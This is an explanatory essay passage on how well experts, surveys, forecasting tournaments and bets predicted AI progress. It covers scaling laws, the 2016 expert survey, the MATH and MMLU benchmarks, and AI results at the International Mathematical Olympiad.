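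The same reasoning explains part of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. If we treat the answer to a three-digit sum as three independent digits (some answers have four), a score of 8% means about 43% accuracy on each digit, and 80% means about 93%. Models that score under 1% would be getting less than 22% of the digits right. Measured per digit, the improvement looks more gradual, though it is still large. The choice of model sizes also exaggerates the jump. GPT-3 is 13 times larger than the next model down, whereas each of the other models is at most three times larger than the one before. The jump in two-digit addition is harder to explain in these ways, because accuracy rose from 12% to 56% when model size only doubled.

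The objection partly helps forecasters, because a developer who tracks the probability of each correct token may see progress while the exact-match score is still near zero. But most forecasting questions use the exact-match score, which is often the one that matters in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. Forecasters also can't apply the smoother measure to an ability that nobody has thought of testing.

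### Forecasting scores from scale, 2025 and 2026

Recent research has made benchmark scores more predictable, at least under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy follows a simple law if developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. The logarithm of accuracy changes as a power of compute, so that roughly

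−ln(accuracy) = a / C^b

where C is the training compute and a and b are constants for each benchmark. Imagine a benchmark on which ten times more compute halves the left-hand side. Accuracy would then go from 1% to 10%, then to 32% and 56%, with each step costing ten times more than the last. The first step looks like a sudden breakthrough, but all three lie on one curve.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some scores level off as models grow and others get worse, so no single formula fits them all. It instead trains a neural network to continue the curves, using past accuracy and the loss on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) models scores on different benchmarks as the result of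 shared underlying capabilities, because the scores tend to rise together. It also allows for differences between families of models.

These are errors on benchmarks that already exist, for models similar to ones already trained. Forecasts of AI in general rely on messier data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes forecasts of task performance as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. Developers often give a model extra training on the kind of task in a benchmark, which can make scores look more predictable but also mixes the effect of the model's size with the effect of when they trained it.

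The most dangerous abilities may be the hardest to extrapolate, because small models score zero on them and those scores are consistent with almost any future result. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving models graded amounts of help with each problem, partly so that safety teams can judge at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Even models that fail completely without help improve smoothly as the hints increase, which shows how far each one is from succeeding alone. A curve combining hint level and model size reliably forecast unaided accuracy. In one comparison, a curve fitted only to the same models' unaided scores predicted too much progress.

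Other researchers look inside the network. Induction heads are a good test case because they appear abruptly during training while the loss falls smoothly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) goes further and predicts the timing in individual training runs from an earlier change inside the network. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran training in which the ability could not develop. With simple artificial languages, the warning sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs. They then designed a language in which the early change was useful for its own sake, and the sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter sign, which combined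 several parts of the mechanism, gave none in either case, and its predictions had a correlation of 1.000 with the actual timing. The researchers could design that sign only because others had already worked out how induction heads operate, and nobody has worked out the mechanisms behind most abilities.

With all these methods, someone must also choose the ability in advance. Brown and colleagues invented the stray-symbol test for the GPT-3 paper, so in 2019 there were no scores to extrapolate. Even for a familiar benchmark, a scaling law predicts the score at a given amount of compute. To predict when a model will reach that score, a forecaster must also predict how much compute developers will buy and whether they will find a better way of training.

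## Survey milestones and forecasting tournaments, 2016 to 2024

By 2016 some researchers were collecting forecasts for whole lists of AI milestones, although nobody had asked for a forecast of in-context learning. A list fixed in advance includes unremarkable outcomes as well as famous ones, so it tests forecasters more fairly than individual cases such as Go or driverless cars.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

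The best-known list comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. It included 32 narrow tasks, from writing Python code to folding laundry. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that it would be feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

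In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He counted only forecasts for the first five and a half years because of the one-year allowance in the definition. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. Some verdicts were debatable, so he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15. He judged every task, so slow progress affects the tally as much as fast progress.

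Levermore first calculated a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his mind about StarCraft, which he had counted as met, and about a program that explains its own play in a game, which he had counted as unmet. These changes raised the score to 0.21.

The revised score is easy to reproduce. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last of the three probabilities whose date had passed. One task, winning the World Series of Poker, counted as 90% likely, and it had happened. Seven counted as 50% likely, and three of them had happened. The other 24 counted as 10% likely, and six of them had happened. The score is therefore

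B = (0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

Levermore also rescored the forecasts with every date 1.5 times further away, and again with every date 1.5 times closer. Both changes made the score worse, which suggests that the experts had the overall pace about right, though the rounding exaggerates the effect. The last column of the table avoids the rounding by using the probability at five and a half years, read from straight lines between the three dates for each task.

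| Forecast | Brier score with Levermore's rounding | Brier score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| The experts' own dates | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| A 28% chance for every task | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The bottom row shows that someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible, and gave each the same 28% chance, would have scored as well as the experts. The experts were right about how many tasks AI would manage, but their views about which ones hardly improved their score.

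Levermore is more generous to the experts on this point. He randomly reassigned their dates to the tasks, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But he did this only once. With his rounding, the average score over all possible reassignments is about 0.27, which is better than 0.31, and roughly one in nine reassignments would match or beat the experts' score.

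### Faster in language, slower in games

Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The table groups his judgments by kind of task. The expected numbers again come from linear interpolation between the dates.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected by early 2023 | Judged met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | 12 | 3.2 | 6 |
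| Speech, images, video and music | 7 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The individual tasks show the same split. AI had failed to achieve four tasks by their 50% date, all of them in games or robotics: StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. It had achieved six tasks before their 50% date: writing good Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no established answer, explaining its play in a game, transcribing speech, and making a video from a photograph. The experts had put the 50% date for each of these six ten years away.

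Seven games is a small sample. If their outcomes were independent and the forecasts calibrated, the chance of one success or none would be about 4%. But the outcomes weren't independent, because several depended on the same methods and on whether the same few laboratories were interested.

Two features of the questions make the games look worse. Some questions tested how quickly a program could learn rather than how well it could eventually play. One milestone was to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and another was to win at Go after far less practice than AlphaGo had. The definition of feasibility is a bigger problem, because it can include milestones that no laboratory has attempted. A laboratory might have been able to win at Angry Birds within a year, but if none tried, Levermore had no achievement to count. He acknowledges that his tally is probably too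 low for this reason. Companies had much more reason to improve programs that write text and code, so some of the gap between language and games may reflect where they spent their money.

Even so, the result fits poorly with one simple theory of AI surprises, which is that experts underestimate progress on tasks that a program can score and that need no physical skill. Every game meets both conditions, yet games were where experts in this survey most clearly overestimated progress.

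### The same tasks in 2026

Some of the verdicts would now be different. One task was to write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and pass a plagiarism detector. Levermore counted it as unmet because he could find no convincing example. Readers disputed this in the comments under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, and one asked ChatGPT for an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore later thought that GPT-4, released in March 2023, met the standard. The experts' 50% date was 2023, so their forecast was about right.

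The mathematics milestones have changed most. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. The median respondent also gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for the top journals by 2066. AI has since done both. The Putnam result came before even the 10% date, so it was a surprise by the strict definition. No milestone on the list had met that definition by February 2023.

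Folding laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than the experts expected. They gave robots an even chance of doing it as well as people by about the end of 2021, and a 90% chance by 2026. Humanoid robots were still clumsy with their hands at the end of 2025, according to Brooks.

### Brundage's Atari forecasts

Games were not always hard to forecast. In the spring of 2016, Brundage plotted the best programs' scores on several dozen Atari games as percentages of a human player's score. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the past medians and extended both to the end of the year. In May he wrote that the best median would be around 190 to 250% by then if progress was fairly predictable.

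Near the end of the year, DeepMind submitted two papers with new results, one roughly at the bottom of this range and the other roughly at the top. The forecast was about the best program, so only the higher result counts, and it favoured the exponential curve.

This is only one successful forecast over about seven months, and a range that includes both a straight-line and a curved projection is likely to contain the result. But he used much the same method that had worked for him before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He was also extrapolating a score that several teams were working hard to raise, whereas the survey respondents were guessing, years ahead, about games that might attract no serious effort.

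Brundage had given no probability for the 2016 forecast, so he added confidence levels to his next set. He was 80% sure that the best median score would be between 300 and 500% at the end of 2017, and 50% sure that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He also complained about how hard it had been to find his old predictions, which were scattered across social media, where failed forecasts are easy to forget.

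### Two errors that cancelled out

Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed competed for prize money, and most of the questions asked for a quantity, such as a benchmark score. The results of the 69 questions with clear answers were spread evenly over the forecast distributions, as they should be if forecasts are unbiased.

Prieto then separated the questions by subject and found that the even spread had hidden two opposite errors.

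| Subject | Direction of error | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Underestimated | Most questions closed before ChatGPT changed people's expectations |
| Computing power and prices | Overestimated | A temporary rise in the price of graphics chips caused the biggest misses |
| Number of research papers | Overestimated | Counts over six months depend on conference deadlines |
| Economic measures | Slightly overestimated | The error was small enough to be chance |

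Prieto considers whether AI does better on tests than people expect while its effects on the world fall short, but doubts that some of the questions measured those effects at all. One group of questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which has little to do with how useful AI is because most of the machines run scientific simulations and some of the top ones had no graphics chips. The same is true of chip prices, which rose because the pandemic had disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners were buying the same chips.

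The finding on benchmarks is firmer. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmark progress, though he expected forecasters to learn from the experience. None of the biggest misses was close, as it would have been if a record had been broken the day before a question closed.

Other collections of Metaculus questions show less bias. An analysis of 64 AI questions in July 2021 found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias. An earlier tournament, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no overall bias on its 34 questions with known answers, but there were too few to split by subject. Splitting by subject revealed the errors in the later tournament, so the earlier one may have had similar errors that its overall result doesn't show.

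The forecasts were also less informative than usual. Metaculus scores a forecast by

S = log₂( f(x) / u(x) )

where f(x) is the probability density the forecast gave to the actual result and u(x) is the density from spreading probability evenly over the whole range. A score of 1 means the forecast gave the result twice the density that the even spread did. The average in this tournament was 0.70, or about 1.6 times the density, compared with 2.17, or about 4.5 times, for all numerical questions on the site. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions had closed over a year before their outcomes were known, which is unusual there and makes forecasting harder. Within the tournament itself, though, Prieto found no sign that longer waits made forecasts worse. Nor did questions with more forecasters get better answers, perhaps because even the least popular had about 25.

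### How researchers moved their dates

The 2016 survey team also asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later surveys included the same question, so comparing the answers shows how researchers reacted to the surprises of the following years.

| Survey | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
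| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 all appeared in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The 2019 row is not quite comparable because *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used an easier target, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents should therefore have given an earlier date, but they gave almost the same one.

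Zhang and colleagues also asked the 2016 respondents the original question again. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that the shift could be due to chance, but there is no sign that three years of progress had made these researchers expect human-level AI sooner.

Their forecasts for particular tasks were less stable. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arrival of GPT-2 and similar language models between the surveys may explain the change. The 2019 respondents also expected AI to assemble LEGO sets and write hit songs sooner than the 2016 group had.

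The pattern reversed in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% dates for the 32 original tasks came forward by only 1.0 years on average, and 11 of them moved later. This is hard to reconcile with the date for AI doing every human task, which came forward by 13 years. The respondents may have changed their general impression of AI more than their detailed expectations. For example, they still put a famous unsolved problem in mathematics 27 years away, which proved far too long.

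In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, scored various forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had still expected too little, and that superforecasters had expected even less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. Researchers' forecast dates were still changing in 2024, when 1,580 of them answered the survey again. AI Impacts sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

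### Tasks that AI could already do

The 2023 survey included some tasks that AI had essentially already achieved. Grace and colleagues kept all 32 original tasks, whether or not they thought AI had achieved them, so that they could compare results across years. The list therefore still included writing Python code and answering factual questions, which Levermore had judged achieved eight months earlier.

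The survey's method makes some error inevitable for a task that AI has already done, because the 50% date must fall after the survey. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution, which gives no probability to any date before the survey, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. A 50% date a few months away therefore tells us almost nothing, but one several years away suggests that respondents didn't know what AI could do, or that they understood the task to be harder than Levermore did.

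### How the questions shaped the answers

The effects of question wording are larger than most of the changes between surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of all labour being automated within 100 years. When the question was about machines that could do every task, the median was 40 years. Respondents who were instead asked how likely such machines were within 40 years gave a median probability of 30%.

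In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from 2023 and found the same two effects.

| Question in 2023 | Median number of years until a 50% chance | Median chance given for a fixed number of years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% after 20 years, 50% after 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% after 20 years, 10% after 50 |

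Combining such answers requires further choices. A simple average of the years is useless because a few people gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for automating every occupation to 784,000 years. The survey team avoided this problem by averaging probabilities. Adamczewski instead took medians and combined the questions about tasks and occupations, which gave a 50% chance of automation by 2073 instead of by 2047 or 2110. He had little confidence that medians were better than averages, but was more confident that reports should show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%.

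Who replies to the surveys matters less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that AI researchers as a group may be too optimistic about their own field. Within the group, AI Impacts' *FAQ* finds small distortions from who replied, one of them in the opposite direction. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected human-level AI earlier, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

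Question wording also affects how successful the 2016 forecasts appear. Levermore scored only the people who had named years for fixed probabilities. The others had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the first of those dates didn't arrive until 2026. This second group expected slower progress on many tasks, but not all. For example, the first group gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while the second group gave it a 27.5% chance. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that the second group's forecasts were later on five, the same on three and earlier on two.

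If the second group's dates were typically 50% further away, they would have expected about five of the 32 tasks to be achieved by early 2023, not nine. With ten achieved, their forecasts would look like a clear underestimate of AI progress.

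## Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2025

Respondents to the 2016 survey predicted that the main mathematics milestones would come decades later than they did. The mathematics forecasts of 2021 and 2022 are easier to score, because they covered only the next few years and most included probabilities.

In Jacob Steinhardt's contest, which opened in August 2021, forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

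| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Labelling small pictures that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% ranges, so both were surprises in the strict sense. The forecast for MATH was off by much more. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI made roughly as much progress in one year as they had expected in four. Steinhardt had thought even their forecast was too high, writing in 2021 that "This still just seems wild to me," though he gave no probabilities of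 his own. He later gave a talk about the miss, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

The size of the miss was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Steinhardt puts the best score before that at about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The large underestimate would have come the following year instead.

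AI fell short only on the robustness test, in which an attacker may change each pixel of a picture slightly and the model gets credit only if it still labels the picture correctly. Steinhardt found the shortfall worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming more capable faster than it was becoming safe. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, especially when the gap was four points and the result was inside the forecasters' range. Even so, a program can mark this test as easily as MATH, and it requires no physical skill. Like the games in the 2016 survey, it is a checkable task on which experts expected too much.

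### How Minerva reached 50%

The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google built from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that had scored 8.8% on MATH. Google trained PaLM further on 26 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that the usual cleaning of web text tends to destroy. It also put a few worked solutions in the prompt so that Minerva would write out its steps before answering. The score rose to 33.6%.

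The other 17 points came from voting. Minerva solved each problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and Google took the most common final answer. If the model reaches the right answer in 34% of its attempts at a problem, and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the most common answer among a hundred attempts is almost always right. Voting doesn't help on a problem where the model usually makes the same mistake.

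Extrapolating from model size would not have predicted these gains. Steinhardt's group released MATH in March 2021 and calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Minerva exceeded that score with about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters. Researchers described step-by-step prompting of large models, and voting over the answers, only in early 2022, several months after the forecasting contest opened.

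The MMLU result came from a simpler change, training a smaller model on more text. DeepMind had found that developers were building models too large for the amount of training text they used. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%.

### The second year

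In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he scored a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (41st percentile), and accuracy on MMLU reached 86.4%, slightly above his median (66th percentile), so neither result was a surprise. The pooled forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his.

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had already pointed out publicly that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would have given 74.2% in 2022.

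Steinhardt could also check his reasons, because he had written them down. He had listed the likely sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and guessed how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened. But he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text, and he had not considered that a new record-holder might be worse than Minerva in some respect. For example, OpenAI set the 2023 record with a version of GPT-4 that it had trained further on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

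The contest's rules strongly affected the result. An OpenAI version that used a second model to pick the best solution scored about ten points higher, but it had trained on data that the rules forbade. In August 2023 another group reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running programs. Steinhardt's group regarded the tool as a calculator, which human contestants may not use. A forecast of 80% on MATH by mid-2023 was too optimistic under these rules but would have been roughly right under looser ones.

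*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters went on underestimating progress. The claim about superforecasters is fair, but the claim about researchers is not a like-for-like comparison, because no machine-learning researchers had recorded forecasts in the first year. Steinhardt's impression that they would have done badly came from hallway conversations. He suspects that the experts looked better in 2023 partly because they were now giving formal numerical forecasts with a little money at stake, and partly because experts who volunteer forecasts tend to know the subject.

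### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a fuller comparison of the two groups. It ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants were, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They forecast alone, then in teams, and earned rewards for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Their forecasts included the scores AI would reach on MATH and MMLU in 2024 and the year it would first win an olympiad gold medal.

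| Result | Probability from experts in the field | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Three of the four results surprised the superforecasters, but only the olympiad gold surprised the experts. All four depended on the same improvement in language models, so they count for much less than four separate failures. There were also few AI experts. Hadshar reports that only five to nine answered the questions about when general AI would arrive. If equally few answered the questions about these four results, one or two people could have changed the expert figures substantially.

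The superforecasters' opening forecasts on MATH were worse than the table suggests. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were forecasting. They raised their forecasts after taking Minerva into account. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*.

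On the MMLU question, participants were partly forecasting something that had already happened. One person who took part in both this tournament and Steinhardt's contest later said they had skipped the question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it. Forecasters without this inside knowledge were guessing at the abilities of an unreleased model as much as at future research.

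Across all subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule. The organisers attributed the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

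Extrapolating from past results could not have predicted the AI results, because in 2022 competition mathematics had no run of steady gains like the one in the Atari scores that Brundage had extrapolated. There was no record of olympiad medals to extend. On MATH, a line from 6.9% in August 2021 to Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 would have reached 100% by the middle of 2023, about 30 points too high. A line drawn the day before Minerva appeared would have been almost flat.

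### A bet on olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven points. In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and looked for a near-term event they disagreed about. They chose whether an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave gold an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

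The stake was reputation, measured in bits. A forecaster gains a bit on a rival by giving twice as much probability to what happens:

if AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

if it doesn't, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he was backing the less likely outcome. Christiano at first suggested that observers who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if he won. He softened this after a commenter objected that neither had spent long on the question. Both men thought gold was less likely than not, but by the 10% standard it would be a surprise only for Christiano.

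Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought the result would be weak evidence about trend extrapolation, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

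Some readers thought Christiano had set the odds too low. A former silver medallist who had helped to judge a similar competition said that existing algebra software could probably solve most olympiad geometry problems. In a year with two geometry problems, a program would start with 14 points and could reach gold by solving an easy combinatorics problem and one more in algebra or number theory. The reader estimated that a purpose-built program might have scored 35 points in the 2015 olympiad without much general ability. Christiano accepted part of the argument. He had raised his probability for gold above the 4% he gave for the hardest problem because a program had four chances to get a favourable set of problems.

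Other forecasts from that spring were also cautious. In April 2022, Barnett and a colleague offered to bet at even odds that AI would pass at most one of several milestones by the start of 2026. The list in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* includes 90% on MATH without a calculator, 80% on every subject in MMLU, and olympiad gold under stricter rules. After Minerva's result, Barnett said he had significantly revised his expectations. The Metaculus forecast for olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven, which still put it in 2029.

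### Silver by formal proof

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a score of 28 out of 42 on that year's olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. The company used two systems, AlphaProof for algebra and number theory and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. Together they fully solved four of the six problems and scored no points on the other two, both in combinatorics.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. This makes proving theorems similar to playing Go, because a program can try moves and automatically check whether it has won.

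1. A language model translates about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. The translations can be inaccurate, but a slightly wrong problem is still a problem to practise on.
2. A neural network proposes possible next steps in a proof, and a tree search explores the promising ones, much as AlphaGo explored moves.
3. When the search finds a proof or a disproof, Lean checks it, and training makes the steps that led there more likely in future.
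4. Faced with a hard olympiad problem, the system generates many variations on it and trains on those too, until it can solve the original.

People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. The result would therefore not have met the conditions of the bet even with one more point.

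AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but this didn't count as solving the hardest problem, to which Christiano had given a 4% chance. To avoid arguments later, he had defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The last exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. The silver medal itself was not a great surprise to him, as he had given about a 20% chance to a bronze or silver.

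Forecasts moved quickly after that. The Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened a week later, and its 21 forecasters gave a median date of December 2025. Opinion on the original bet was still divided. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% at some point after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024.

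### Gold in ordinary language

Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that AlphaProof had set a high baseline, so a result could make headlines without being very informative. People did learn something new from the results, mainly because of how the systems worked.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems for 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the company's description of its test, in which the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, and the olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's. The market on the bet jumped to 93% and later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour,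 with Christiano's agreement.

These were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of working before answering. Such a model can try an approach and start again after a mistake, and its results improve when it runs for longer before answering. Google's version followed several lines of reasoning at once and combined them. OpenAI measured the advance by how long the problems take strong human solvers. It estimated about 0.1 minutes for primary-school word problems, one minute for MATH, ten for a harder American contest called AIME, and a hundred for the olympiad.

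OpenAI stressed that it had not built a specialised mathematics program. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher Alexander Wei as saying the model reached this result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general improvements in reinforcement learning and in the use of thinking time. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* treats this generality as the most impressive part of the result. Outsiders had to take the claim on trust at first because the model was experimental. OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with the same ability for many months, according to a statement quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

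The idea that forecasters underestimate AI on checkable tasks fits the 2024 results better than the 2025 ones. In 2024, Lean checked every proof AlphaProof produced. The 2025 models wrote proofs in English that ran to several pages. Wei described olympiad proofs as hard to verify, and a program that compares final answers can't tell a sound argument from a plausible one with a gap. Training on problems with checkable answers probably taught the models much of what they needed, but neither company fully explained how it rewarded good proofs. Competition mathematics is still easier to judge than most writing, because expert markers nearly always agree on whether a proof works.

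None of the gold-medal systems in 2025 solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem and the one Christiano's rule picked that year. The event he had given a 4% chance therefore did not happen in the four years, although the one he had given an 8% chance did. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 in July 2026.

### Careless forecasters or a new method?

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, a possibility Steinhardt raised himself. His prize money was about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and it displayed the current score, which may have led less informed forecasters to stay close to that score.

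Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if the limit on width hadn't kept him from drawing the curve he wanted. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group could enter any probability distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

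Carelessness would also have spoiled the other forecasts, but the same people, with the same website and small prizes, came within 2.3 points on video recognition and 3.8 on robustness. Carelessness seems a good explanation only for Hypermind's second MMLU forecast, which was below what two published models could already do together.

The case that new methods caused the surprise is stronger. PaLM was larger than any model tested on MATH in 2021, yet it scored 8.8%, below the 12.7% that forecasters expected for June 2022. All the excess over the forecast came from extra training on mathematics, worked steps and voting. A year later, when forecasters knew about those techniques, Steinhardt and Metaculus forecast MATH well. Forecasts for the olympiad followed the same pattern. In 2022 nobody had a general model that improved by thinking for longer. Forecasts made after the silver medal, when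 reasoning models were about to appear, were much closer.

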